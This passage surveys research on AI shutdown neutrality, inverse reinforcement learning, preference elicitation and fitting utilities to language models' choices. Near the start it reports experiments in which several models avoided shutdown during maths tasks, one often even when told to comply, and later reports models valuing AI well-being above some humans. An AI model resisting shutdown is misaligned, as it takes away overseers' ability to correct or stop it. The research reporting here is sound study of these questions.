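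Thorstad also doubts that the shutdown theorem shows a need for neutrality. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that respects people's wishes would also have a reason to obey. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) relies on the evidence such a request provides. Its agent knows that its estimate of utility may be wrong, so it has an incentive to let a human switch it off. But *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that such an agent may ignore the command if the human is likely to be mistaken.

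Thorstad's dog has learned to care what Thorstad wants, but Thornley and his co-authors intend POST as a failsafe for agents that haven't learned to care what people want. If people asked an agent that cares only about making paperclips to stop, it would learn that they dislike its plans but would have no reason to comply. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether training can make agents neutral more reliably than it can make them respect people's wishes. Thornley expects it can, because a trainer can easily observe how long an agent runs, but Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

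The experiments Thorstad reviews don't settle whether agents will respect such requests. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When they were instructed to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad considers these results weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. They are also weak evidence that AI systems wouldn't resist, because clearer instructions help only if a model is already inclined to follow them.

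## Can an AI agent learn a person's state-dependent preferences?

In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent observes what people do and looks for a reward function that would explain it, so a designer doesn't have to know what people want and put numbers on it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists had independently developed very similar mathematics. It also describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. The project improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

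### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Many different rewards always fit the same behaviour. Choose any number h(s) for each environment state s, and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · Σ p(s′|s, a) · h(s′) − h(s).

Here p(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, the sum is over all next states s′, and β is the discount factor, by which a reward is multiplied for each step it is delayed. The person gains h on entering an environment state and loses it on leaving, so the best course of action stays the same. Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999 and called the change "potential-based reward shaping".

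Suppose Clara can walk straight from home to the office or stop at a café on the way. We can set β to 1 because the walk is short. Let h be 6 at the café and 0 at home and at the office:

| Step | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to café | −3 | −3 + 6 = 3 |
| Coffee, then café to office | 5 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Home straight to office | 0 | 0 |

Going by the café earns Clara a total of 2 points under either reward, so she goes that way. Under the first reward, she dislikes the detour but loves the coffee, while under the second, she enjoys the detour and doesn't much want the coffee. The learner can't determine which reward is correct, even with complete information about Clara's beliefs.

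*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of behaviour observed in one environment can remove this ambiguity. If the reward depends only on the environment state, and not on the action, then in some environments behaviour determines it up to an added constant. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions. It adds that a person's behaviour also doesn't determine the reward in situations they never get into.

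A learner can still select one reward by convention, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does. This gives a definite answer, but it may not be the person's true reward, just as the answer we got by assuming that Mr Smith's utility was state-independent could also have been wrong.

The learner also needs a model of how well people pursue what they want, because someone who always takes the best action for a reward behaves exactly like someone who always takes the worst action for the opposite reward (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018). In the most common models, people choose optimally, choose better actions more often than worse ones, or balance reward against keeping their behaviour varied. Skalse and Abate argue in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that real people are more complicated than any of these models,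 and work out how far behaviour can depart from each before the inferences go wrong.

### What happens when the environment changes

Suppose the café starts closing on half of mornings without warning. When Clara finds it closed, she walks on to the office. Setting off for the café is now worth −3 + 0.5 × 5 = −0.5 under the first reward and 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5 under the second. An assistant planning her route will send her straight to work if it has learned the first reward, and to the café if it has learned the second.

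A smaller change can be enough. If h at the café were −600, the detour would score −603 and the coffee 605, again totalling 2. If the café then closed on only one morning in a hundred, the trip would be worth −603 + 0.99 × 605 = −4.05, and the assistant would avoid it. Under the first reward, the trip would still be worth 1.95. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, under many standard models of behaviour, an arbitrarily small change in the environment can make a learned reward unreliable. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a small error in the discount factor can have a similar effect, though a wrong assumption about how noisily people choose doesn't necessarily do so.

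These are worst cases, and a learner can avoid some of them with extra assumptions. One such assumption is that a particular action in each environment state has a known reward. For example, a study of serialised fiction assumed that readers who stop reading get nothing more from the story. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions.

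An agent can also observe the person in two environments. Suppose Clara's choices are noisy in the standard way, so that the natural logarithm of the ratio of her café trips to her direct trips equals the difference in value between the two routes. Let d be the value of the detour and c the value of the coffee, with the direct route worth 0. If she took the café route 7.4 times as often as the direct route when the café was always open, then d + c = 2. If she takes it only 0.6 times as often as the direct route now that the café is closed half the time, then d + 0.5c = −0.5. These equations give c = 5 and d = −3, which is the first reward. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant.

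But this calculation assumes that Clara knows about the new opening hours. If she hasn't noticed them yet, she will still go by the café 7.4 times as often. The second equation becomes d + 0.5c = 2, and the solution is c = 0 and d = 2. The learner will conclude that she likes the walk and has no interest in coffee.

### Does she expect rain, or does she hate getting wet?

Clara also takes an umbrella to work every morning. Carrying it costs her 1 unit of utility, so she should take it if the chance of rain multiplied by the cost of getting wet is more than 1. Two explanations fit equally well:

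| | Chance of rain she expects | Cost of getting wet | Expected cost without an umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| She expects rain | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| She hates getting wet | 0.1 | 12 | 1.2 |

This is the familiar problem that we can infer only the product of probability and utility from choices. It matters when an assistant packs Clara's bag. Suppose she reads and believes a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain. The expected loss from going without an umbrella is now 0.6 under the first explanation and 3.6 under the second.

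If the assistant wrongly assumes she was expecting rain, it will leave the umbrella at home, and she will lose 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 units on average. If it wrongly assumes she hates getting wet, it will pack the umbrella, and she will lose only 0.4. An assistant that considers both explanations equally likely should therefore pack the umbrella, because the expected loss is 0.2 instead of 1.3, but it can calculate this only if it keeps track of both explanations.

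Watching Clara under many different forecasts would help. She will take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 50 per cent if getting wet costs her 2, and when it is above about 8 per cent if getting wet costs her 12. But the learner also has to know how she interprets the forecasts. If getting wet costs her 4, she will take the umbrella when she thinks the chance of rain is above 25 per cent. If she also thinks forecasters exaggerate and halves every figure, she will take it only when the forecast is above 50 per cent, and a learner that assumed she trusted the forecasts would infer a cost of 2.

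Economists usually deal with this by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. They can also assume that they know the reward and infer people's beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server cares only about winning the game, and inferred what servers believed about how each direction of serve affected their chances. The assumption is reasonable for professional tennis, but few everyday activities have such a clear goal.

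*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers people who judge an AI's behaviour without seeing all of it. A learner that knows exactly how these people form beliefs from what they see can infer their values up to an ambiguity that the paper describes precisely, and in some cases no ambiguity remains. But the learner would first have to find out how they form beliefs.

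Inferring beliefs and desires together is harder. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trained a system to infer both from the paths that agents took. The system judged whether an agent believed each of 24 items was open or closed, and was right 76 per cent of the time. That figure overstates its ability because most of the items were open. On the items that agents believed were closed, its F1 score, which combines how many of these items it found with how often it was right when it named one, was only 33 per cent. Guessing "open" every time would have scored zero, so the system had learned a little about false beliefs.

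A learner that can't tell which explanation is right can still work out what each one implies. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes this approach to AI agents whose picture of the world we can only partly infer. It examines which actions an agent might take in a new situation, given what its past behaviour leaves open. With the 30 per cent forecast, the learner could conclude only that Clara might or might not take the umbrella.

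People's beliefs and habits can also change while the AI agent is observing them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning to pursue it. The paper proves guarantees for some methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

Even an AI that perfectly separated a person's beliefs from their values would have to decide what to do about mistaken beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health. The paper leaves open whether an AI should help them get cigarettes, as they want, or act on what they would want if they knew the facts.

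### Learning a utility for whole acts

An agent could also learn a single utility for each act as a whole, without separating beliefs from values or assuming state-independence. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*.

Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an online shop's employee who has to decide what to do when a customer asks for a refund. The employee can pay at once, refuse, or ask the customer to send the product back for inspection. The outcome depends on the state, which is whether the product is faulty and whether the customer is telling the truth. The learner lists each act's outcome in every state and turns the list into numbers. It then looks for a function that gives higher scores to the acts the employee prefers, using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that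 gives a range of plausible scores as well as a best estimate.

This approach allows for more kinds of preference than Savage's formula does. The value of an outcome can depend on the state. An act's score also doesn't have to be a sum over states, so the function can represent an employee who is cautious about uncertain probabilities.

Like state-indexed values, the score has the disadvantage of not separating the employee's beliefs from their values. Suppose the shop starts checking customers' claims, and lying becomes rare. An employee who refused refunds because they thought most customers lied would start paying them, while one who wanted to save the shop's money might not. An AI that had learned only the scores would have no basis for predicting what either employee would do. It could treat the checks as an extra input, as Benavoli and colleagues suggest for known facts such as the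 price, but it would need examples of choices made with and without the checks.

The method also learns how a person ranks the acts, but not how much better one is than another. In one demonstration, Benavoli and colleagues gave the method 30 comparisons generated from a hidden utility curve. The curve it learned had a somewhat different shape but implied the same preferences.

Benavoli and colleagues also confirm the point in *The Off-Switch Game* that an AI has a reason to defer to people who sometimes choose by mistake only if it is unsure about their utilities. In 1,000 simulations, an AI that used only its single best estimate of those utilities never deferred to the human.

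### Should people state their preferences or show them?

People can also tell an agent what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether this works better than letting the agent see people's past choices. They recruited American adults online and analysed the results of 267, after excluding 23 who had pasted text into their instructions and six whose instructions were uninformative.

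Each participant chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices for them. Afterwards, they chose between the lotteries in 13 new pairs themselves. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the participant's first 13 choices and another the written instructions, and compared how well each predicted the new choices. A choice by either agent could determine the participant's bonus, so participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously.

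| What the AI agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |

The advantage of choices over instructions is statistically clear but small. Two choices were enough to match the written instructions, as long as they weren't from the easy pairs. The AI-written instructions did almost as well as the choices, which suggests that text can convey these preferences but that people find it hard to write. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of people and instructions for 28 per cent. When one agent was better for them, people picked it only 56 per cent of the time, which is not significantly better than chance.

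The results were similar with GPT-5.4, except when the models had both kinds of information and these pointed to different choices. In those cases, Claude followed the written instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49 per cent.

The experiment doesn't show which method is better for state-dependent preferences. Every lottery came with its odds, so the agent didn't have to guess what people believed, and the prizes were sums of money unconnected to events in their lives. Instructions could have an advantage when beliefs are unknown. Clara could write, "I know it seldom rains here, but I hate getting wet," which an agent couldn't learn just by watching her carry an umbrella every morning. The experiment didn't test whether people would think to write this, or whether it would be accurate.

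### When should an agent ask?

People may find it easier to say how much they value something when they are experiencing it. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, note that home buyers visit ten homes on average, and 80 per cent know whether a home is right for them as soon as they step inside. They model an agent that controls a home's heating and cooling, and assume that people answer its questions more accurately and with less effort when the questions concern conditions similar to the present or recent past. For instance, they assume that people can compare two summer days more easily in summer than in winter.

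The agent asks questions like "How much would you have to save on electricity to accept one degree more for an hour?" The simulated users' preferences are state-dependent because the indoor temperature they like best varies with the weather. Someone whose basic preference is 20°C might want 23°C indoors when it's 35°C outside, but 17°C when it's 5°C outside.

Perrault and Boutilier tested the agent on simulated users over 1,000 hours, with real temperature and electricity price data. They subtracted the cost of bothering the user from the value of a comfortable home:

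| Strategy | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Never ask and never adjust the temperature | $514 |
| Ask every hour | $664 |
| Ask every hour, but stop after 200 questions | $861 |
| Ask only when the answer is worth more than it costs | $892 |
| Know the user's preferences from the start | $1,248 |

The selective agent asked about 180 questions. It had only a small lead over the agent that asked 200 at the start, but that lead grew when the season changed. In a longer test, the simulation moved from winter to summer and back. The agent that had used up its questions did badly in summer because it knew only what users wanted in winter. The selective agent asked more questions when summer began, but not when winter returned, because it already knew enough about winter. If the model's assumption is right, an agent should save some of its questions until conditions change. The simulations can't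 test this assumption because the simulated users were programmed to follow it.

The questions also measure preferences in dollars. If a dollar is worth more to someone in winter, when their heating bills are high, the same dollar amount will reflect a stronger preference in January than in July.

Other systems focus on which question to ask. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people choose investments. It picks the question expected to reduce its uncertainty the most, and can ask people to compare two options, describe what they want in their own words, or confirm a rule. Unlike a simple list of priorities, these rules can be conditional, but they concern the features of the investments and how much the person cares about them, rather than events such as losing a job. Tiwari and colleagues tested the system only on simulated investors.

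An agent can't always wait for the relevant state before asking. If it has to buy Ben's flood insurance, it needs to know beforehand how much he would value money after a flood. If it has to place Mr Smith's bets, it needs his answer before the operation. It can only ask them to imagine these events, and in Perrault and Boutilier's model, people answer least accurately about conditions far from anything they have recently experienced.

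## Do the preferences that language models state predict what they do?

Researchers can ask a language model about thousands of imagined outcomes, far more than they could ask a person. They usually ask which of two outcomes it prefers, then fit a utility function to its answers. If that function also predicted what the model does in other tasks, developers could use a questionnaire to detect unwanted goals before the model acted on them.

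### Fitting a utility function to noisy choices

A language model may change its answer when someone repeats a question or swaps the order of the options. Random-utility models allow for this by letting an outcome's utility vary around an average from one choice to the next. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, assume that the utility of each outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

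P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z.

Suppose a model chooses $5,000 over a pet parrot 84 per cent of the time, and the parrot over a coffee mug 69 per cent of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the square root of the sum of any two is 1. Since Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(0.5) is 0.69, we can give the mug a mean utility of 0, the parrot 0.5 and the $5,000 1.5. The model should then choose the $5,000 over the mug 93 per cent of the time, because Φ(1.5) is 0.93. If it instead chose the mug half the time, no three means would fit its answers with these variances. With hundreds of outcomes, a computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted frequencies are as close as possible to the observed ones.

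A large difference in fitted utility therefore means that the model chooses one outcome over the other very reliably. It doesn't show how much the model would give up to get the outcome it prefers.

Mazeika and colleagues ask each question with the options in both orders and pool the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent between the outcomes.

### Utility Engineering

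The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* are short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each question presents two outcomes, and the model must choose the one it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". There are too many pairs to test them all, so a program picks the ones whose answers are likely to be most informative.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model had a clear preference between most pairs of options (completeness), whether its preferences avoided cycles (transitivity), and how well a utility function fitted its answers. Larger models did better on all three. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, tended to have lower error in their fitted utilities (a correlation of −0.77).

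The models also valued uncertain outcomes at close to the probability-weighted average utility of the possible results. In open-ended questions, they consistently picked the outcome they had rated highest. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, Mazeika and colleagues report that models would trade two lives in Norway for one in Tanzania and valued the well-being of AIs above that of some humans. Retraining a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly reduced its political bias, including in new scenarios.

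Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models already have value systems. Coherent answers are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. A model that only reported how a typical aid worker would rank the outcomes would also give complete and transitive answers that fit a utility function. To tell whether a model tries to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly, we have to look at what it does outside questionnaires.

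### Do preferred outcomes work as incentives?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they say they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in four domains. The outcomes in three domains were saving some number of people of a particular religion, people of a particular nationality, or animals of a particular species. The outcomes in the fourth were political proposals.

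On the 5 per cent of pairs kept back for testing, the fitted utilities predicted the model's choice correctly 94.4 per cent of the time on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and domain. Some of these choices were easy to predict because the models almost always preferred to save more members of the same group. But accuracy averaged 92.1 per cent for the political proposals, which don't involve numbers of members to save.

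Next, Zhou and Ackerman told each model that it was in a writing contest, and that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's text won. The model wrote an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical incident or a translation from Chinese. It did each task once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which weren't shown the outcomes, judged which text was better.

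The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference. The judges called more than half of the 8,400 pairs of texts ties. In the rest, they chose the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a statistically clear improvement.

Zhou and Ackerman also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better and that the judges would notice. This table shows how often the judges chose the text written with the first version of the prompt, leaving out ties:

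| Versions compared | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| With or without an appeal to try hard | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

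The appeal to try hard had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also changed features of the texts that a computer could count. For example, incident reports became 66 words longer on average with the appeal, but less than two words longer when the model was writing for a preferred outcome.

Weak incentives don't seem to explain why preferred outcomes failed to improve the texts, because larger differences in utility didn't reliably produce better ones. The tenth of pairs with the largest differences had the highest win rate, at 57.3 per cent, but the rate didn't rise steadily with the difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't lead to better work than a contest with nothing at stake. The models could have written better, since the appeal to try hard had easily improved their ordinary texts, and the texts written for preferred outcomes were no better than those.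 Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences don't motivate models as similar preferences might motivate an animal. However, an incentive depends on beliefs as well as preferences. Trying harder is worth

(increase in the chance of winning) × (chance that the sponsor pays) × (utility of the outcome)

to the model, less any cost of the effort. If a model recognised the contest as a test, or thought the sponsor was fictional, it would have no reason to try harder, however much it valued the outcome. The harmful causes are some evidence against this explanation, since a model that didn't believe in the sponsor would have no reason to write worse for one of them. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that they expected models' training to have discouraged, so the models may have been reacting to the harmful wording without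 considering whether anyone would pay.

Zhou and Ackerman also suggest that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern, but this doesn't follow for tasks that consist of choosing. A model that ranks some nationalities above others might not write a better essay to save people from the ones it prefers, but it could still favour those people if asked to allocate medical aid. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their pattern of refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models, because of the cost.

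### A consistent ranking can hide inconsistent amounts

An agent that buys things for people needs to know which option they prefer and how much they value each one. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether language models judge these values consistently. They described a user's preferences to a model and asked it for the most the user would pay for an item, such as a flight. They also showed it two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

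Suppose the model answers that the user would pay up to $400 for a morning flight and $500 for an evening flight, and the flights cost $300 and $350. The user would gain $100 from the morning flight and $150 from the evening flight, so the evening flight could cost another $50 before the user became indifferent between them. If the model answers $90 when asked directly how much more the evening flight could cost, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

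A model can rank options consistently but be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. Suppose it judges that, at their current prices, flight B is $10 better for the user than flight A, flight C is $10 better than B, and C is $50 better than A. These answers all fit the ranking C, B, A, but the two steps from A to C add up to $20 instead of $50. A test for cycles would miss this inconsistency. *Utility Engineering* couldn't detect it either, because it asks models only which outcome they prefer.

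Ford and colleagues wrote three user descriptions each for flights, apartments and hotels. They asked six models 300 questions, 15 times each, and averaged the answers to reduce random variation. For each description, they then looked for the dollar values that came closest to reproducing the averages:

| Model | Error for flights | Error for apartments | Error for hotels | Comparisons in conflict | Preference reversed |
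|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 65% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 88% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 42% | 2.1% |

Each error is the typical gap between the model's answers and the best-fitting values, as a percentage of the listed prices. The "in conflict" column shows how often a direct comparison disagreed with the values of the individual items by more than chance would explain. The last column covers cases where the two types of question clearly favoured different offers, so an agent would have chosen differently for the user depending on which type it asked.

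Ford and colleagues could rule out a single set of dollar values for each of the nine descriptions with five models, but for only four descriptions with Qwen, even though Qwen's errors for hotels were the largest. Qwen's answers probably varied more between attempts, which makes a real inconsistency harder to distinguish from chance.

The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user whichever item they buy. This might be false for an expensive apartment, which would leave the user with less to spend on everything else. But the errors for apartments were small, so a change in the value of money is unlikely to explain the much larger errors for hotels, which cost less. Ford and colleagues caution against comparing the three domains too closely, because their question sets differed.

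People's stated prices also change with the wording of a question. Ford and colleagues didn't give people the same test, so the results don't show that models are less consistent than the people they stand in for. The results also concern a model's judgments about someone else, so they don't show how consistently it would value things for itself.

### Estimating preferences from economic choices

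Two other studies estimate models' preferences from tasks that economists use with people. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measures attitudes to risk. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) measures the weight models give to their own payoff, another player's payoff, inequality and the environment.

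Buchanan and Foster start from the way a language model chooses each token, which is a word or part of a word. The model gives every token i a score u(i), called a logit, and chooses it with probability

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens j and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Economists use the same formula for people's noisy choices. They have to infer a person's scores, but anyone can read the logits of a model whose developer has published its weights. The formula applies to every answer a model gives, including the answer to a sum, so it doesn't show that the logits measure preferences. Buchanan and Foster therefore also test whether the choices behave as preferences should.

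They gave 12 models pairs of portfolios, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ in per cent, and had them answer with a single token. They assume that a portfolio's utility is

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. Another number, κ, converts differences in V into differences between logits. Take a safe portfolio with a return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one with a return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. At a temperature of 1, the estimates for two of the models imply:

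| Model | β | κ | V of safe portfolio | V of risky portfolio | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.003 | 0.632 | 5.6 | 7.0 | Risky, 71% of the time |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | 0.098 | 4.5 | −1.0 | Safe, 63% of the time |

All 12 models were averse to risk, and β varied almost fourfold between them. They always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and their preferences rarely formed cycles. But when the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one label over the other. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two.

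Buchanan and Foster correct for the position of the options by showing each pair in both orders. Suppose being option A raises a portfolio's logit by 2, and one portfolio is worth 1 more than the other. Option A's lead is 3 when the better portfolio comes first and 1 when it comes second. Half the difference between these leads is 1, which is the difference in value with the effect of position removed.

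Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned a small Llama model to have a β of either 0.0001 or 0.0045, then estimated β on new pairs as 0.000087 and 0.00456. The estimates are close to the targets, but given the reported standard errors, both are off by more than chance would explain. The test shows that the method can recover a known preference about portfolios, but not that the preference would carry over to other decisions. They leave that question open, as well as whether a model's attitude to risk would stay the same if it could reason before answering.

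Abels and colleagues address the first of these questions for a different set of preferences. They had three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, play three games with a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt described. Players contribute to a public good in one game, can contribute to avoid a shared loss in another, and draw on a resource that may run out in the third. The models also completed 15 tests of preferences, such as dividing money between themselves and someone else. Ten of the tests were established, and Abels and colleagues designed the other five.

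In games like these, a mistake can look like a preference. A player who overuses the shared resource may not care about the environment, or may not have thought beyond the current round. Abels and colleagues allow for five kinds of imperfect decision: a player might give less weight to later rounds, look only one round ahead, choose inconsistently between actions of similar value, tend to repeat its last action, or occasionally choose at random. They estimate these tendencies together with the preferences, so that uncertainty about one carries over to the other. Accounting for the tendencies improved their predictions of choices in new scenarios, but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee a unique separation of preferences from mistakes.

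The tests did not predict well how the models played. In the tests, all three models valued their partner's money about as much as their own, but in the games, they gave it almost no weight. Suppose each token a player contributes to the public good returns 0.5 tokens to the player and 0.8 to the partner, so the player loses 0.5 tokens overall. A model that cared only about money would contribute everything if it valued both players' money equally, as in the tests, and nothing if it valued only its own.

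The models also gave less weight to the environment in the games than in the tests. Difficulty planning ahead can't fully explain these differences. Even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, every model earned more for itself in every game than its test answers predicted.

Abels and colleagues gave language models written instructions to adopt particular preferences, such as caring only about the environment. Preferences and decision-making tendencies estimated from one game usually predicted a model's choices in another game at least as accurately as assuming that the model perfectly pursued the preferences in its instructions. Some of this success may come from habits that carry over between games, because the researchers transferred the estimated tendencies as well as the preferences.

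The instructions had different effects in different games. When told to care only about the environment, models gave it an average weight of 0.98 out of 1 in the game about avoiding a shared loss, but only 0.42 in the game about the shared resource. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each set of instructions and each game, so we don't know how much the estimates depend on the wording.

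### What these designs can show about state-dependence

A questionnaire can include the state in the description of an outcome, as in "you receive $100 after a flood". The fitted utilities would then resemble those that Karni and Schmeidler's method obtains from Mr Smith, and the random-utility formula would allow them to differ between states. However, the model has to fill in whatever a short description leaves out. A model that valued every year of life equally would trade two lives in Norway for one in Tanzania if it expected the person saved in Tanzania to live twice as long. An auditor would need evidence beyond these answers to separate the model's preferences from its beliefs about the people saved.

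None of the four studies from 2026 changes only the state while keeping the payoff the same. Zhou and Ackerman change which outcome the sponsor will fund. Ford and colleagues change the user, the items and the prices, and Buchanan and Foster change the returns and risks of the portfolios. Abels and colleagues change many features of the games at once, and they assume in their utility function that a token is worth the same whatever else has happened. If a token were worth more to a model after a shared loss, this assumption would lead them to attribute the resulting choices to another preference or to a mistake.

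Noisy choices could show how the value of money differs between states, which perfectly consistent choices would not. The downhearted Mr Smith prefers a coin flip for $100 to a certain $36 whether or not his wife lives. The coin flip's expected utility is higher by 14 if she lives and by 7 if she dies. If he chose according to the logit formula with a κ of 0.1, he would take the coin flip 80 per cent of the time if she lives and 67 per cent if she dies. An observer could work out from these frequencies that money is worth half as much to him if she dies.

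This works only if Mr Smith's choices are equally noisy in both states. If grief made him choose less carefully, κ might fall to 0.05 while money kept its value, and the frequencies would be the same. Buchanan and Foster assume κ is the same for every prompt, which would rule out that explanation for a language model. But in their experiment, adding an irrelevant portfolio changed how strongly models preferred one option to another. If mentioning a flood had a similar effect, we couldn't assume that the flood had changed what money was worth to the model.

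## How can an AI agent be audited for state-dependent preferences?

An agent's choices determine only the product of its beliefs and utilities. An auditor who also knew the agent's beliefs could divide by them to find its utilities, and the obvious way to learn a language model's beliefs is to ask it for probabilities. Two studies from 2026 do this with medical decisions. They show how much an auditor can learn from stated probabilities, and where belief and utility still can't be separated.

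### Inferring costs from diagnoses

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave short descriptions of patients to four models: GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. In one conversation, a model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

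Yamin and colleagues then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions. Write p for the stated probability, c_FP for the cost of diagnosing a healthy patient, c_FN for the cost of missing an ill one and c_defer for the cost of deferring. The expected costs are:

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Diagnose | (1 − p) · c_FP |
| Rule out | p · c_FN |
| Defer | c_defer |

Suppose a model rules out a condition when its probability is below 15 per cent, diagnoses it above 40 per cent and defers in between. At 15 per cent, ruling out and deferring must have the same expected loss, so the loss from a missed illness, c_FN, is c_defer/0.15, where c_defer is the loss from deferring. At 40 per cent, diagnosing and deferring must have the same expected loss, so the loss from a false alarm, c_FP, is c_defer/0.6. For this model, a missed illness is therefore four times as bad as a false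 alarm. Real models don't switch at exact thresholds, so the study estimates these losses with the logit formula for noisy choices.

If we describe false negatives and false positives as the same outcome, "a wrong diagnosis", the ratio c_FN/c_FP measures how much worse that outcome is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. In that sense, it estimates state-dependent utility.

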